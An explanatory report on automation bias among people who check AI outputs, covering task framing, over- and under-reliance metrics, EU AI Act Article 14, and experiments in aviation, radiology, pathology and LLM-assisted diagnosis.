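# How Task Framing Affects Automation Bias in People Who Monitor AI Outputs

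## What automation bias is and what a monitor is asked to do

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with an automated system to rely on its output instead of seeking and weighing information themselves. Psychologists first studied it among pilots. It now matters for anyone who checks an AI system's work, such as a radiologist reviewing a flagged scan or a programmer reading code written by a language model, because a check adds nothing unless the checker looks at something besides the AI's answer.

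Such checks can be very small. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) hired online workers to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. One screen shows a short emissions table from a company called Jelmoli, below the sentence "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI." Scope 3 covers indirect emissions along a company's value chain, such as those from business travel. The worker answers the question "Is this correct?" by clicking "Correct", or by clicking "Incorrect" and typing in the right value.

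The table has 533 in the Scope 3 row under 2020, so the AI's figure matches. To check this, the worker has to find the row and column, compare the digits, and apply the rules at the foot of the screen. Under those rules, a figure counts only if it covers the whole company and gives an absolute amount in tonnes. Clicking "Correct" without checking takes a second. If the sentence had given 869 instead, a worker who only glanced at the table for a matching number would still have found one, in the 2019 column. The researchers wrote the "AI" figures themselves and included errors like this on purpose.

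### Commission errors and omission errors

Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues developed the concept of automation bias in aviation research in the 1990s, as automated aids took over more of navigation and fault diagnosis. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, quote the definition from Mosier's group: people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and in automation bias it replaces checking other information. A pilot who accepts the computer's diagnosis without looking at the engine gauges has shown automation bias even if the diagnosis turns out to be right, while a pilot who checks the gauges and then agrees has not, even if it turns out to be wrong.

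Mosier's group distinguished two errors that follow from the habit. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated suggestion although other available information contradicts it. For example, a writer lets the spelling checker change a client's surname even though the client's letter, open on the desk, shows the correct spelling. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated system did not flag it, as when a writer types "form" for "from", sees no red line and sends the message.

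Before a commission error, the person has a claim on the screen that they could test, but avoiding an omission error would require searching without any sign that the search was worthwhile. The emissions screen allows only commission errors because every screen shows a claim. If the worker instead had to approve as complete a list of the figures that an AI had pulled from a report, they could make an omission error by failing to notice a missing row.

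### Deciding, reviewing and watching

In this report, a monitor is a person who watches or reviews AI output and can accept, correct or stop it. This definition covers at least three different jobs, which discussions of "human oversight" often treat as one.

In one kind of task, a person makes a decision with advice from an AI. For example, a judge reads an algorithm's risk score before ruling, or a recruiter sees a suitability score next to an application. The question is about the case itself, such as whether to interview the applicant, and the person would have to answer it even if the AI did not exist. The person usually has a file of evidence apart from the score, and a professional habit of reading it.

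Reviewing finished output is a different job, because the AI has already done the work and the person decides whether to accept or correct it. Beck and colleagues' workers did this, as do people who correct AI-suggested labels on thousands of documents used to train further systems, a practice known as pre-annotation. A reviewer who forms a fully independent view of each item repeats the whole task, which is the labour organisations brought in the AI to save. Some reliance on the AI's answer is therefore part of the design, but how much reviewers should rely on it is disputed.

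Another monitoring task is watching a stream for rare failures, as when a pilot supervises an engaged autopilot or an operator follows an AI agent through a long computer task. Most of the time, the monitor should do nothing. A failure can happen at any moment with no on-screen prompt to signal it, and the typical mistake is an omission error.

Real work mixes these tasks. In Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's hiring experiment, participants had to choose the best candidates for two jobs, which is a decision with advice. They first edited scores that an algorithm seemed to have given the applicants, then requested changes to a final selection, and both of these steps are closer to review. The distinction matters when someone proposes a remedy. An instruction that helps a recruiter weigh a score against a CV may do nothing for an operator who has had nothing to assess for an hour, so applying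 evidence from one job to another needs to be justified.

### What task framing covers

Task framing is how someone presents the checking task to the person who does it. The framing can change even when the table, the AI's figure and the worker on the emissions screen all stay the same. It has three parts.

The first part of the task's framing is the question and its wording. "Is this correct?" presents a finished answer for approval. To answer "What were the Scope 3 emissions in 2020?", the worker would have to look up the number in the table, while "Which of these figures is wrong?" would presuppose an error. The phrase "according to the AI" is also part of the framing, because the researchers could have left the source out or attributed the figure to a colleague.

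The instructions and answer options are another part of the task. Beck and colleagues gave their workers a short tutorial, one example each of a correct and an incorrect figure, and the rules at the bottom of each screen. Answering "Correct" takes one click, while answering "Incorrect" takes a click, a search for the true value and some typing. The researchers did not ask some workers for the true value, so that they could test whether the extra effort discouraged people from disagreeing.

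The remaining part is the order and division of the work. On the emissions screen, the AI's figure appears above the table, so the worker reads the answer before the evidence. A designer could reverse this order by withholding the figure until the worker has entered their own reading of the table. Division of work includes whether one person checks or two people check separately, which cases the AI handles alone, and how long each checking session lasts.

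Many factors besides task framing influence automation bias, including how reliable the AI is, what the person already thinks of AI, and whether anyone will hold them accountable. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the bias as the product of technical, psychological, social and normative factors that can interact. Framing is only one group of causes, but an organisation can change it without retraining the model or replacing staff.

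### Counting right and wrong acceptances

When a person can either accept or reject an output, and the output is either right or wrong, there are four possible results.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Person accepts** | Correct acceptance | Error behind over-reliance |
| **Person rejects** | Error behind under-reliance | Correct rejection |

Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Under-reliance is the share of right outputs that the person rejects. Because the two rates have different denominators, a person can score badly on both. Beck and colleagues call over-reliance "undercorrection" and under-reliance "overcorrection". In the older literature on automation, "misuse" and "disuse" mean much the same things.

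Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, and 10 are wrong. One reviewer accepts everything. Another checks each output and catches 8 of the 10 errors, but also rejects 9 of the 90 correct outputs.

| | Accepts everything | Checks each output |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Right outputs rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 10 | 2 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 0 | 8 |
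| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| Over-reliance | 100% | 20% |
| Under-reliance | 0% | 10% |

The reviewer who accepts all 100 outputs is 90% accurate, slightly more accurate than the careful reviewer, but catches none of the 10 errors. The careful reviewer accepts 83 outputs, of which only 2 are errors. Accuracy favors accepting everything because it treats a missed error and a needless rejection as equally bad. If a missed error is *k* times as bad as a needless rejection, the weighted total of mistakes is 10*k* for accepting everything and 2*k* + 9 for checking. Checking is therefore better when *k* exceeds 1.125, leaving aside the reviewer's time. In medicine or aviation, *k* is surely far higher.

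The problem grows as errors become rarer. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are wrong, *O* for over-reliance and *U* for under-reliance. Then

accuracy = 1 − [*p* × *O* + (1 − *p*) × *U*].

A monitor who accepts every output has *O* = 1 and *U* = 0, so their accuracy is 1 − *p*. With 10 errors in 1,000 outputs, that is 99%. A reviewer who catches 8 of the 10 errors is at least as accurate only if they wrongly reject no more than 8 of the 990 good outputs. Better AI therefore makes an inattentive monitor look better. This tends to be hard to see in experiments, because researchers use high error rates to get enough errors to measure. Beck and colleagues scored each worker on seven tables, four of which contained a wrong figure, so a worker who accepted all seven would have been only 43% accurate.

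The two-by-two table works for a person watching a stream if we treat the system's silence as an output meaning "nothing is wrong here". An omission error then falls in the same cell as a commission error, because in both cases the person accepts something false.

These rates can be calculated only if somebody knows which outputs were wrong. Beck and colleagues had values that experts had already settled, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that for many real oversight decisions the true, unbiased outcome is difficult or impossible to identify. A high rate of over-reliance also does not by itself prove automation bias, because a worker may have read the emissions table carefully and misunderstood the accounting rules. Finally, the raw rates don't show whether a person is unable to tell good outputs from bad ones, or is able to but tends to approve outputs. Distinguishing the two requires signal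 detection theory, a method that measures the ability and the tendency separately.

### Automation bias in the Safety Report and the EU AI Act

Automation bias has moved from cockpit research into general AI policy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the risks to human autonomy. The report reviews the evidence and was written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. It finds evidence of automation bias in highly automated tasks and in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary by task, interface and accountability.

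The term "automation bias" also appears in European law, in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems. This legal category includes AI used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings, as well as AI in certain regulated products. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the output. The clause applies in particular to systems that give information or recommendations for human decisions, that is, to deciding with advice. Neighbouring clauses cover watching for anomalies, interpreting the output, overriding it and halting the system with a stop button, so oversight under the article includes quite different jobs.

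Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it without changing its wording. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use (Annex III) and from 2 August 2028 to those tied to regulated products (Annex I). Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

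Laux and Ruschemeier observe that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act mentions, and they consider the legal definition convenient but scientifically simplified. It omits the search for information, which Mosier's group treated as central. They also criticise where the Act places the duty. It requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to enable awareness of the bias, but does not require anyone to prevent it. Article 14 specifies how to divide the checking work only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, except where Union or national law considers this disproportionate in policing, migration, border control or asylum. For other systems, a provider could arguably satisfy the clause on automation bias with a clear warning and some training material,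 while the organisation using the system decides whether its reviewers see the AI's answer before or after the evidence.

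## How strong automation bias is in experiments

People miss errors in every kind of work, so measuring automation bias requires comparing how many they miss with the system to how many of the same errors they miss without it. In *Automation*, a 1998 report to NASA, Skitka made this comparison with 80 students on a simulated flight task.

### The same events with and without an aid

Each student used a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target, which took up most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge in the red returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did not press a button for it. There were 100 of these events over eight flights of about eight minutes each.

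Half the students had a monitoring aid, an on-screen panel that displayed alerts about events and instructions for responding. Skitka warned these students that the aid could miss events or give faulty information, but told them the gauges and the map were always accurate. The other half heard nothing about an aid and had to watch the instruments themselves.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and at six others it gave a directive that the instruments contradicted. Skitka describes it as 94% reliable on each count. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Neither group received a prompt for these events, so the difference comes from having had an aid for the rest of the session. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the correct reading was on the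 same screen, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The aid still improved the students' total scores. The table breaks the averages down by what the aid did. Skitka does not report how the unaided students did on the six events with a wrong directive, but subtracting the other rows from their total leaves about 6.

| Average correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
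| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 events with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid scored an average of 88.67, barely above the 88 they would have scored by always obeying it and never looking at an instrument. They got an average of 5.64 of the aid's 12 failures right, but lost almost as much through mistakes on events that the aid had handled correctly.

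Skitka's discussion section gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six is 59% accuracy. The table's totals add up only if the 2.44 figure is right. The students followed 65% of the wrong directives, so Skitka may have confused the two figures.

Too much faith in the aid does not seem to explain the errors, because students underestimated its accuracy. Afterwards, they estimated that it had announced about 81% of events and that about 82% of its directives were correct, when both figures were 94%. Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students answered the question after the flights, so they may have been rationalising their own behaviour. Students with the aid did not find the task easier or track the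 target better than those without it.

Skitka ran a follow-up with 144 students, mainly to test verification prompts and two-person crews. The averages were similar to those in the earlier experiment, at 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of six. The students in both experiments had practised for a few minutes and took part for course credit, whereas professionals have more skill and usually more reason to care about the answer.

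### Wrong advice to medical professionals

Several experiments in medicine have tested professionals. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

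Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists classified correctly.

| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are some of the largest effects in the medical literature on automation bias, but the 60-percentage-point gap for inexperienced radiologists combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade magazine, reports that the researchers acknowledged they had not compared these results with radiologists working without AI. If the inexperienced group would have classified 60% of the images correctly on their own, right suggestions raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by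 40. If they would have managed only 40% alone, the gain was 40 points and the loss 20. The experiment cannot distinguish these cases, and even this calculation assumes that the images with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings.

A smaller study in Sánchez's review includes the missing comparison. Ten readers from the UK's breast screening service examined 60 cases both with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers detected a median of 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These cancers correspond to the unannounced events in Skitka's work. The size of the drop is uncertain because the study had only ten readers and its cases deliberately included many AI errors.

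In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) also collected unaided judgements and found a smaller effect. They asked 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on screen. The AI was a real cell detector, very accurate on about half the images and error-prone on the others. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells in the sample.

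In 67 of the 560 AI-assisted estimates, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The expert corrected a mistake in 29 of these and abandoned a correct answer in 38. The researchers therefore report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 of 560). They note that earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%, and cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgement by 26%.

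The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, not a rate of over-reliance. The 560 include every image on which the AI was right and every image the expert had already got wrong, so most of them may have offered no chance to make this error. Dividing by only the cases in which the expert was right and the AI was wrong would give a higher figure. But some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. Estimates of tumour cells are known to vary widely, and an expert who says 27% one day might say 23% two weeks later. Rosbach and colleagues had no group that repeated the task unaided, so they could not subtract these accidental changes.

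Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it, but the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Across all the images, the experts' estimates were closer to the truth with the AI than without it, whether or not they were under time pressure.

Language models give advice in a more persuasive form because they can argue fluently for a wrong diagnosis. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial of how doctors respond to such errors. *Trust or Verify?* sets out the protocol, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically.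 They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research.

Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included planted errors. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the error-free group and 76.1% in the other group. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the adjusted difference in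 reasoning scores on those cases would be about 28 points.

This trial also had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm from wrong advice with the loss of help from correct advice. Another trial suggests that the help may be small. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians difficult written cases in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, and Sánchez reports median scores of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. If correct advice added as little in Pakistan, most of the 14 points would be harm from wrong advice. This is a guess, because the two trials used different doctors, cases and models.

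People may also defer to wrong advice whoever gives it. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount with either label. Some of what researchers measure as automation bias in diagnosis could therefore be a general tendency to trust bad advice. That tendency doesn't explain why Skitka's students made errors on unannounced events, when they had no advice to follow.

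### Experts who resist the advice

The trial by Goh and colleagues can also be read as evidence of under-reliance. GPT-4 working alone scored a median of 92% on the same cases, 16 points above the median for physicians who had access to it. Physicians would apparently have done much better by copying its answers. The researchers suggested, but did not test, that some physicians dismissed correct suggestions that conflicted with their first impression. The researchers also suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts. If so, some physicians may never have seen the answers GPT-4 gave when working alone, and so could not have rejected them.

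Rosbach and colleagues report that their pathology experts also seemed unwilling to accept suggestions that contradicted their first estimate, whether the suggestions were right or wrong. They conclude that automation bias was probably not the main bias in their experiment.

Less skilled people may do better by following the AI more often. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students who had not yet begun clinical placements, 65 students became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. The weakest students gained the most. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, which suggests that they noticed its influence but could not tell whether it helped them.

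A much larger study also found a net benefit. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to standard reading by two radiologists. Screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and cut the reading workload by 44%. The readers with AI support may well have missed some cancers because the AI did not flag them, as in the small experiment with 60 cases. But people can make such errors and still do better overall when the AI is right often enough. Skitka's students also made errors of this kind while doing better overall.

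Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, tried to work out why experiments disagree about automation bias. Among the studies they collected, they count nine that found it and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who judged such things as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two more used people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them tasks unlike their real work. Three others tested experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four of the studies without automation bias also tested experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. (These groups add up to ten positive studies, and the survey's list of nine cites one study twice, so the count is approximate.)

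Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the reported bias comes from participants who had no incentive to review the recommendations properly. Online workers earn more by finishing quickly, and nothing happens to them if they misjudge a stranger's risk of reoffending. This is plausible, but the experts who worked on familiar tasks had both a stake in the outcome and expertise, so the survey cannot separate the effects of the two. Many of the studies that found bias also asked for predictions about the future, which are hard to check. A simple count of studies also gives a small study that found no effect the same weight as a large one that found an effect.

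The medical experiments support the part about expertise. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate completely), and the score fell by 0.06 with each step up through four levels of experience. Yet even the very experienced radiologists, doing the familiar task of reading ordinary mammograms, got fewer than half right when the suggestion was wrong. They might have been more careful with a real patient, but none of these experiments tested that.

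### Bias or reasonable trust

Someone who follows wrong advice has not necessarily judged badly. A person who takes an umbrella because of a reliable forecast of rain chooses sensibly, even if the day stays dry. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, argue that experiments on AI-assisted decisions often ignore this difference between a wrong answer and a bad decision. Their test for an experiment is whether a perfectly rational participant could work out the best response from the information the researchers provided. That participant would need to know how the researchers score each answer, and enough about how the evidence and the AI's advice relate to the truth to estimate probabilities.

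Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary study about booking flights. A participant who books gains $0.50 if the flight is on time and loses $1 if it is delayed. A participant who declines loses $0.50 if the flight is on time and gains $0.80 if it is delayed. If *p* is the probability of a delay, then

expected value of booking = 0.5(1 − *p*) − *p* = 0.5 − 1.5*p*

expected value of declining = −0.5(1 − *p*) + 0.8*p* = −0.5 + 1.3*p*.

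Booking is better only when *p* is below 1/2.8, or about 36%. A participant who doesn't know the payoffs might consider only whether the flight will probably be on time, and so book at a 40% risk of delay. The researchers would score this as a mistake, and might call it over-reliance if an AI had recommended the booking, even though the participant was answering a different question from the one they scored.

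Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions, published at computing conferences between 2018 and 2021. In 39 of the studies the task had a right answer, and all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only ten gave participants the information that a rational person would need, seven in every condition and three in some conditions. Another four did not give enough detail in the published description to tell. The objection therefore undermines much of the research that surveys like Ziadeh and Knoche's count. The sample does not include the aviation and medical experiments described above, so each needs its own assessment.

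Skitka's first experiment passes the test best. The students knew that the instruments were always right and that the aid was not, so when the two disagreed, the best response under any sensible scoring rule was to go by the instruments, however often the aid failed. Students with the aid also tracked the target with the joystick no better than the others. So if relying on an aid that announced 94% of events freed some of their limited attention, this brought no measurable benefit in tracking that could justify their omission errors.

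The mammography experiment is much weaker evidence of overreliance. Suppose a reader choosing between two categories is right 80% of the time alone, and the AI's mistakes are independent of the reader's. When they disagree, the better bet is whichever of them is right more often. After seeing ten correct suggestions in a row, the reader could reasonably suppose that the AI is right more than 90% of the time, and follow it. But the researchers then made the AI right in only 70% of the next 40 cases, so the reader would have done better to keep their own answer. The results are good evidence that suggestions strongly influence radiologists, but they can't show that the radiologists gave the suggestions more weight than they had reason to.

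The pathology results have a similar weakness. Rosbach and colleagues asked experts for a percentage but scored it by whether it fell above or below 25%, so an expert who moved from 26% to 24% after seeing a lower AI estimate could count as showing automation bias. In their statistical model, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. The researchers cite work suggesting that it is generally rational to give independent, well-intentioned advice a weight of about one half.

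The screening readers and the doctors in Pakistan are intermediate cases. The same ten readers found fewer of the missed cancers with the AI than without it, and because the doctors were randomly assigned, the planted errors probably lowered their scores. These findings concern how the AI affected performance, and they hold whether or not anyone behaved irrationally. To judge whether the doctors were biased, we would also need to know how easily they could have recognised the planted errors from the case descriptions and their usual reference works.

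## What people look at when they check a recommendation

A person who follows wrong advice may never have looked at the evidence against it, may have looked without taking it in, or may have understood it and sided with the AI anyway. The wrong answer is the same in each case, but the remedy differs. For example, a reminder to open the gauges doesn't help someone who has already opened them. To tell these failures apart, researchers have recorded which information people open, how long they spend on it, what they remember of it, and where they look on an image.

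### How a recommendation steers attention

Suppose a radiologist is looking for tumours on a chest X-ray. Without AI, they have to search both lungs, and nothing in the image shows when they have searched enough. Now suppose an AI system has drawn a box around a spot in the left lung.

The box marks one possible tumour, which changes the question from "Is there a tumour anywhere?" to "Is this spot a tumour?" The second question takes far less work to answer. Much of a recommendation's value comes from this narrowing, but it also encourages shallow checks, like the emissions worker's glance for a matching number.

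The box also marks a location, so the radiologist looks there early. They find the tumour sooner if the box is right, but start by studying a harmless shadow if it is wrong.

After judging the spot, the radiologist has to decide whether to keep searching, and the box is a natural place to stop. Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024), in *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, point out that people have no clear memory of where they have already looked and can rarely search a scene exhaustively, so they have to decide when to stop on some other basis. In an earlier experiment by Moher, a conspicuous object irrelevant to the task made people give up sooner and miss more targets.

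Radiologists may skip areas where the AI has not drawn a box. This is partly reasonable, because if the AI marks most tumours, an unmarked area is less likely to contain one. But the radiologist's own search matters most for the tumours the AI missed.

### Counting the checks

To test whether people skip evidence, researchers need a task where they know exactly how much evidence is enough to check a recommendation. Dietrich Manzey and his colleagues in Berlin, including Bahner, Reichenbach and Onnasch, used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. The system can develop nine different faults in its oxygen or nitrogen supply. When one occurs, an alarm comes on and an automated aid names the fault. The operator then sends a repair order, which works only if it is for the right fault.

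The simulation hides the tank levels, flow rates and history graphs that would confirm the diagnosis. The operator has to click on each one to see it for ten seconds, and the computer logs every click. For each fault, the researchers worked out in advance which checks would settle whether the diagnosis was right. Simple faults need two readings and harder ones need three or four. The hardest need two readings and two test adjustments to the system, because another fault has similar symptoms. The operator's score is

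share of necessary checks made = necessary checks made before the repair order ÷ all necessary checks.

An operator who opens two of three necessary readings scores 67%, however many other readings they open.

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch trained 56 engineering students on this system. Afterwards, 42 of them worked with an aid and 14 diagnosed every fault themselves. All 56 also had to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. The researchers told the students with an aid that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong.

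While the aid was right, the students made an average of 93.5% of the necessary checks, and this share stayed stable over two hours. Over time, they opened fewer readings that were useful but not necessary, which looks more like a sensible way to save effort than bias. They made 97.6% of the necessary checks for the simplest faults and 91.1% for the hardest, where checking took the most work. On the hardest faults, students whose aid carried out the whole repair tended to skip the test adjustments.

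Despite this thorough checking, 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without one identified the same fault correctly. The three versions of the aid, which ranged from naming the fault to carrying out the repair, produced similar error rates. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened all the information they needed to see that it was wrong.

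This was surprising, since earlier experiments by Bahner, Manzey and others had suggested that people follow wrong advice because they skip checks. In those experiments, between 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, generally without verifying it properly. Only a minority of those who made every necessary check followed it.

### Looking without taking in

The time students spent on each reading suggests why some missed the aid's error. While the aid was right, students who later followed its wrong diagnosis spent about as long on each reading as the others did. When the aid was wrong, the students who caught the error slowed down sharply, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit. Those who missed it kept their usual pace, as if the readings had agreed with the aid.

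Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what information such people had absorbed. They gave 88 new students the most automated aid and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. The students then reported what the aid had diagnosed, which readings they had opened, and how the important readings related to each other. The researchers compared these reports with the log of clicks.

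| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Students who received a wrong diagnosis from the aid | 42 | 88 |
| Followed it | 18 | 11 |
| Followed it after skipping a necessary check | 7 | 6 |
| Followed it after making every necessary check | 11 | 5 |

Five students in the second experiment made every check and still followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as it would have been under the fault the aid named, but the reading they had opened showed a much lower flow. The fourth had opened two readings but could not recall how they related. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not give a clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the necessary readings.

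Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere. They also cite a simulator study in which pilots looked at their autopilot's mode indicator and still made errors about which mode it was in.

The three students may instead have read the nitrogen flow correctly but later remembered a value that fit the diagnosis they had committed to. Mosier's group has also reported pilots who remembered cues that were not there. The students who caught the error also had an advantage in the memory test, because a reading that exposes a mistake is easier to remember than one that seems routine. The unchanged pace in the first experiment favours inattention over bad memory, because pace was measured while people were checking. Still, the direct evidence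 about what people took in comes from only five students.

Across the two experiments, 16 of the 29 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had made every necessary check. An organisation that audited its reviewers by logging which documents they opened would have passed all 16. The proportion may be lower elsewhere, because these students had just spent hours learning to check and had a short, fixed list of readings to open. Reviewers who have to decide for themselves what counts as a sufficient check have more opportunities to skip something.

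### What makes attention drift

Parasuraman and Manzey had already proposed that both kinds of failure come from attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) combines automation bias and complacency, the insufficient monitoring of an automated process, in one attentional model. Researchers had usually treated them as separate problems. In this model, several tasks compete for a person's limited attention. If an automated system seems to have one task under control, the person shifts attention to the others. They may then check fewer sources, or go through the same checks with less thought.

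The model explains why complacency appears when manual tasks compete with a simultaneous automated task for a person's attention. Skitka's students also had to track a target, and Manzey's had to record carbon dioxide levels. The model also fits the review's findings that experts become complacent too and that simple practice does not eliminate complacency, since skilled people also have limited attention. It is less clear how the model applies to someone reviewing a single document. The competing task might be the next document in the queue, but experiments with simultaneous tasks do not test this.

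Manzey and colleagues add two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis raises trust, so the person puts less effort into checking. If nothing goes wrong, the saved effort acts as a reward, so they check even less. A visible failure has the opposite effect, which the researchers expected to be much stronger.

The second experiment tested these loops by varying what students experienced before the final wrong diagnosis. Half of them saw the aid fail at the start of the session. Within each half, some students received five correct diagnoses and others received 20.

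Students who had experienced an early failure of the aid were much less likely to follow its final wrong diagnosis. Only 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not experienced one. In the longer sessions, students who had seen the aid fail made 97.4% of the necessary checks on its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. Their trust slowly recovered as the aid kept giving correct diagnoses, but they continued to check just as thoroughly.

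The experiment gives less support to the idea that success gradually reduces checking. Students who had never seen the aid fail came to trust it more, but the share of necessary checks they made did not fall significantly. Three of 22 students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, compared with 6 of 22 after only five. The groups are too small to show that longer experience helped, but there is no sign that it made students more likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues note that these processes normally take months or years, while their sessions lasted a few hours at most.

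*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of wrong advice and missing advice in another process-control simulation. Participants worked with an aid that was right several times in a row. Then, without warning, it gave some of them wrong advice and others none. Both failures slowed diagnosis and made it less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. This suggests that attention isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, the two failures should have harmed performance about equally.

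People with wrong advice already had an answer, which gave them something to look for and a reason to stop looking, while people without advice still had to find one. Wickens and colleagues conclude that an aid should indicate when it is less confident. The result does not show that omission errors are mild, because someone who expects a diagnosis can see that it is missing. Skitka's students could not know that an alert should have appeared unless they were watching the gauges.

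### Seeing the contrary evidence and discounting it

Someone might notice that the gauges contradict the computer and still trust the computer. Skitka's flight experiments could not show how often this happened, because students may not have looked at the gauges. Three further studies in the same 1998 report removed the need to look by giving students a written scenario in which the computer and the gauges disagreed. Students then answered questions to confirm that they understood what each indicated.

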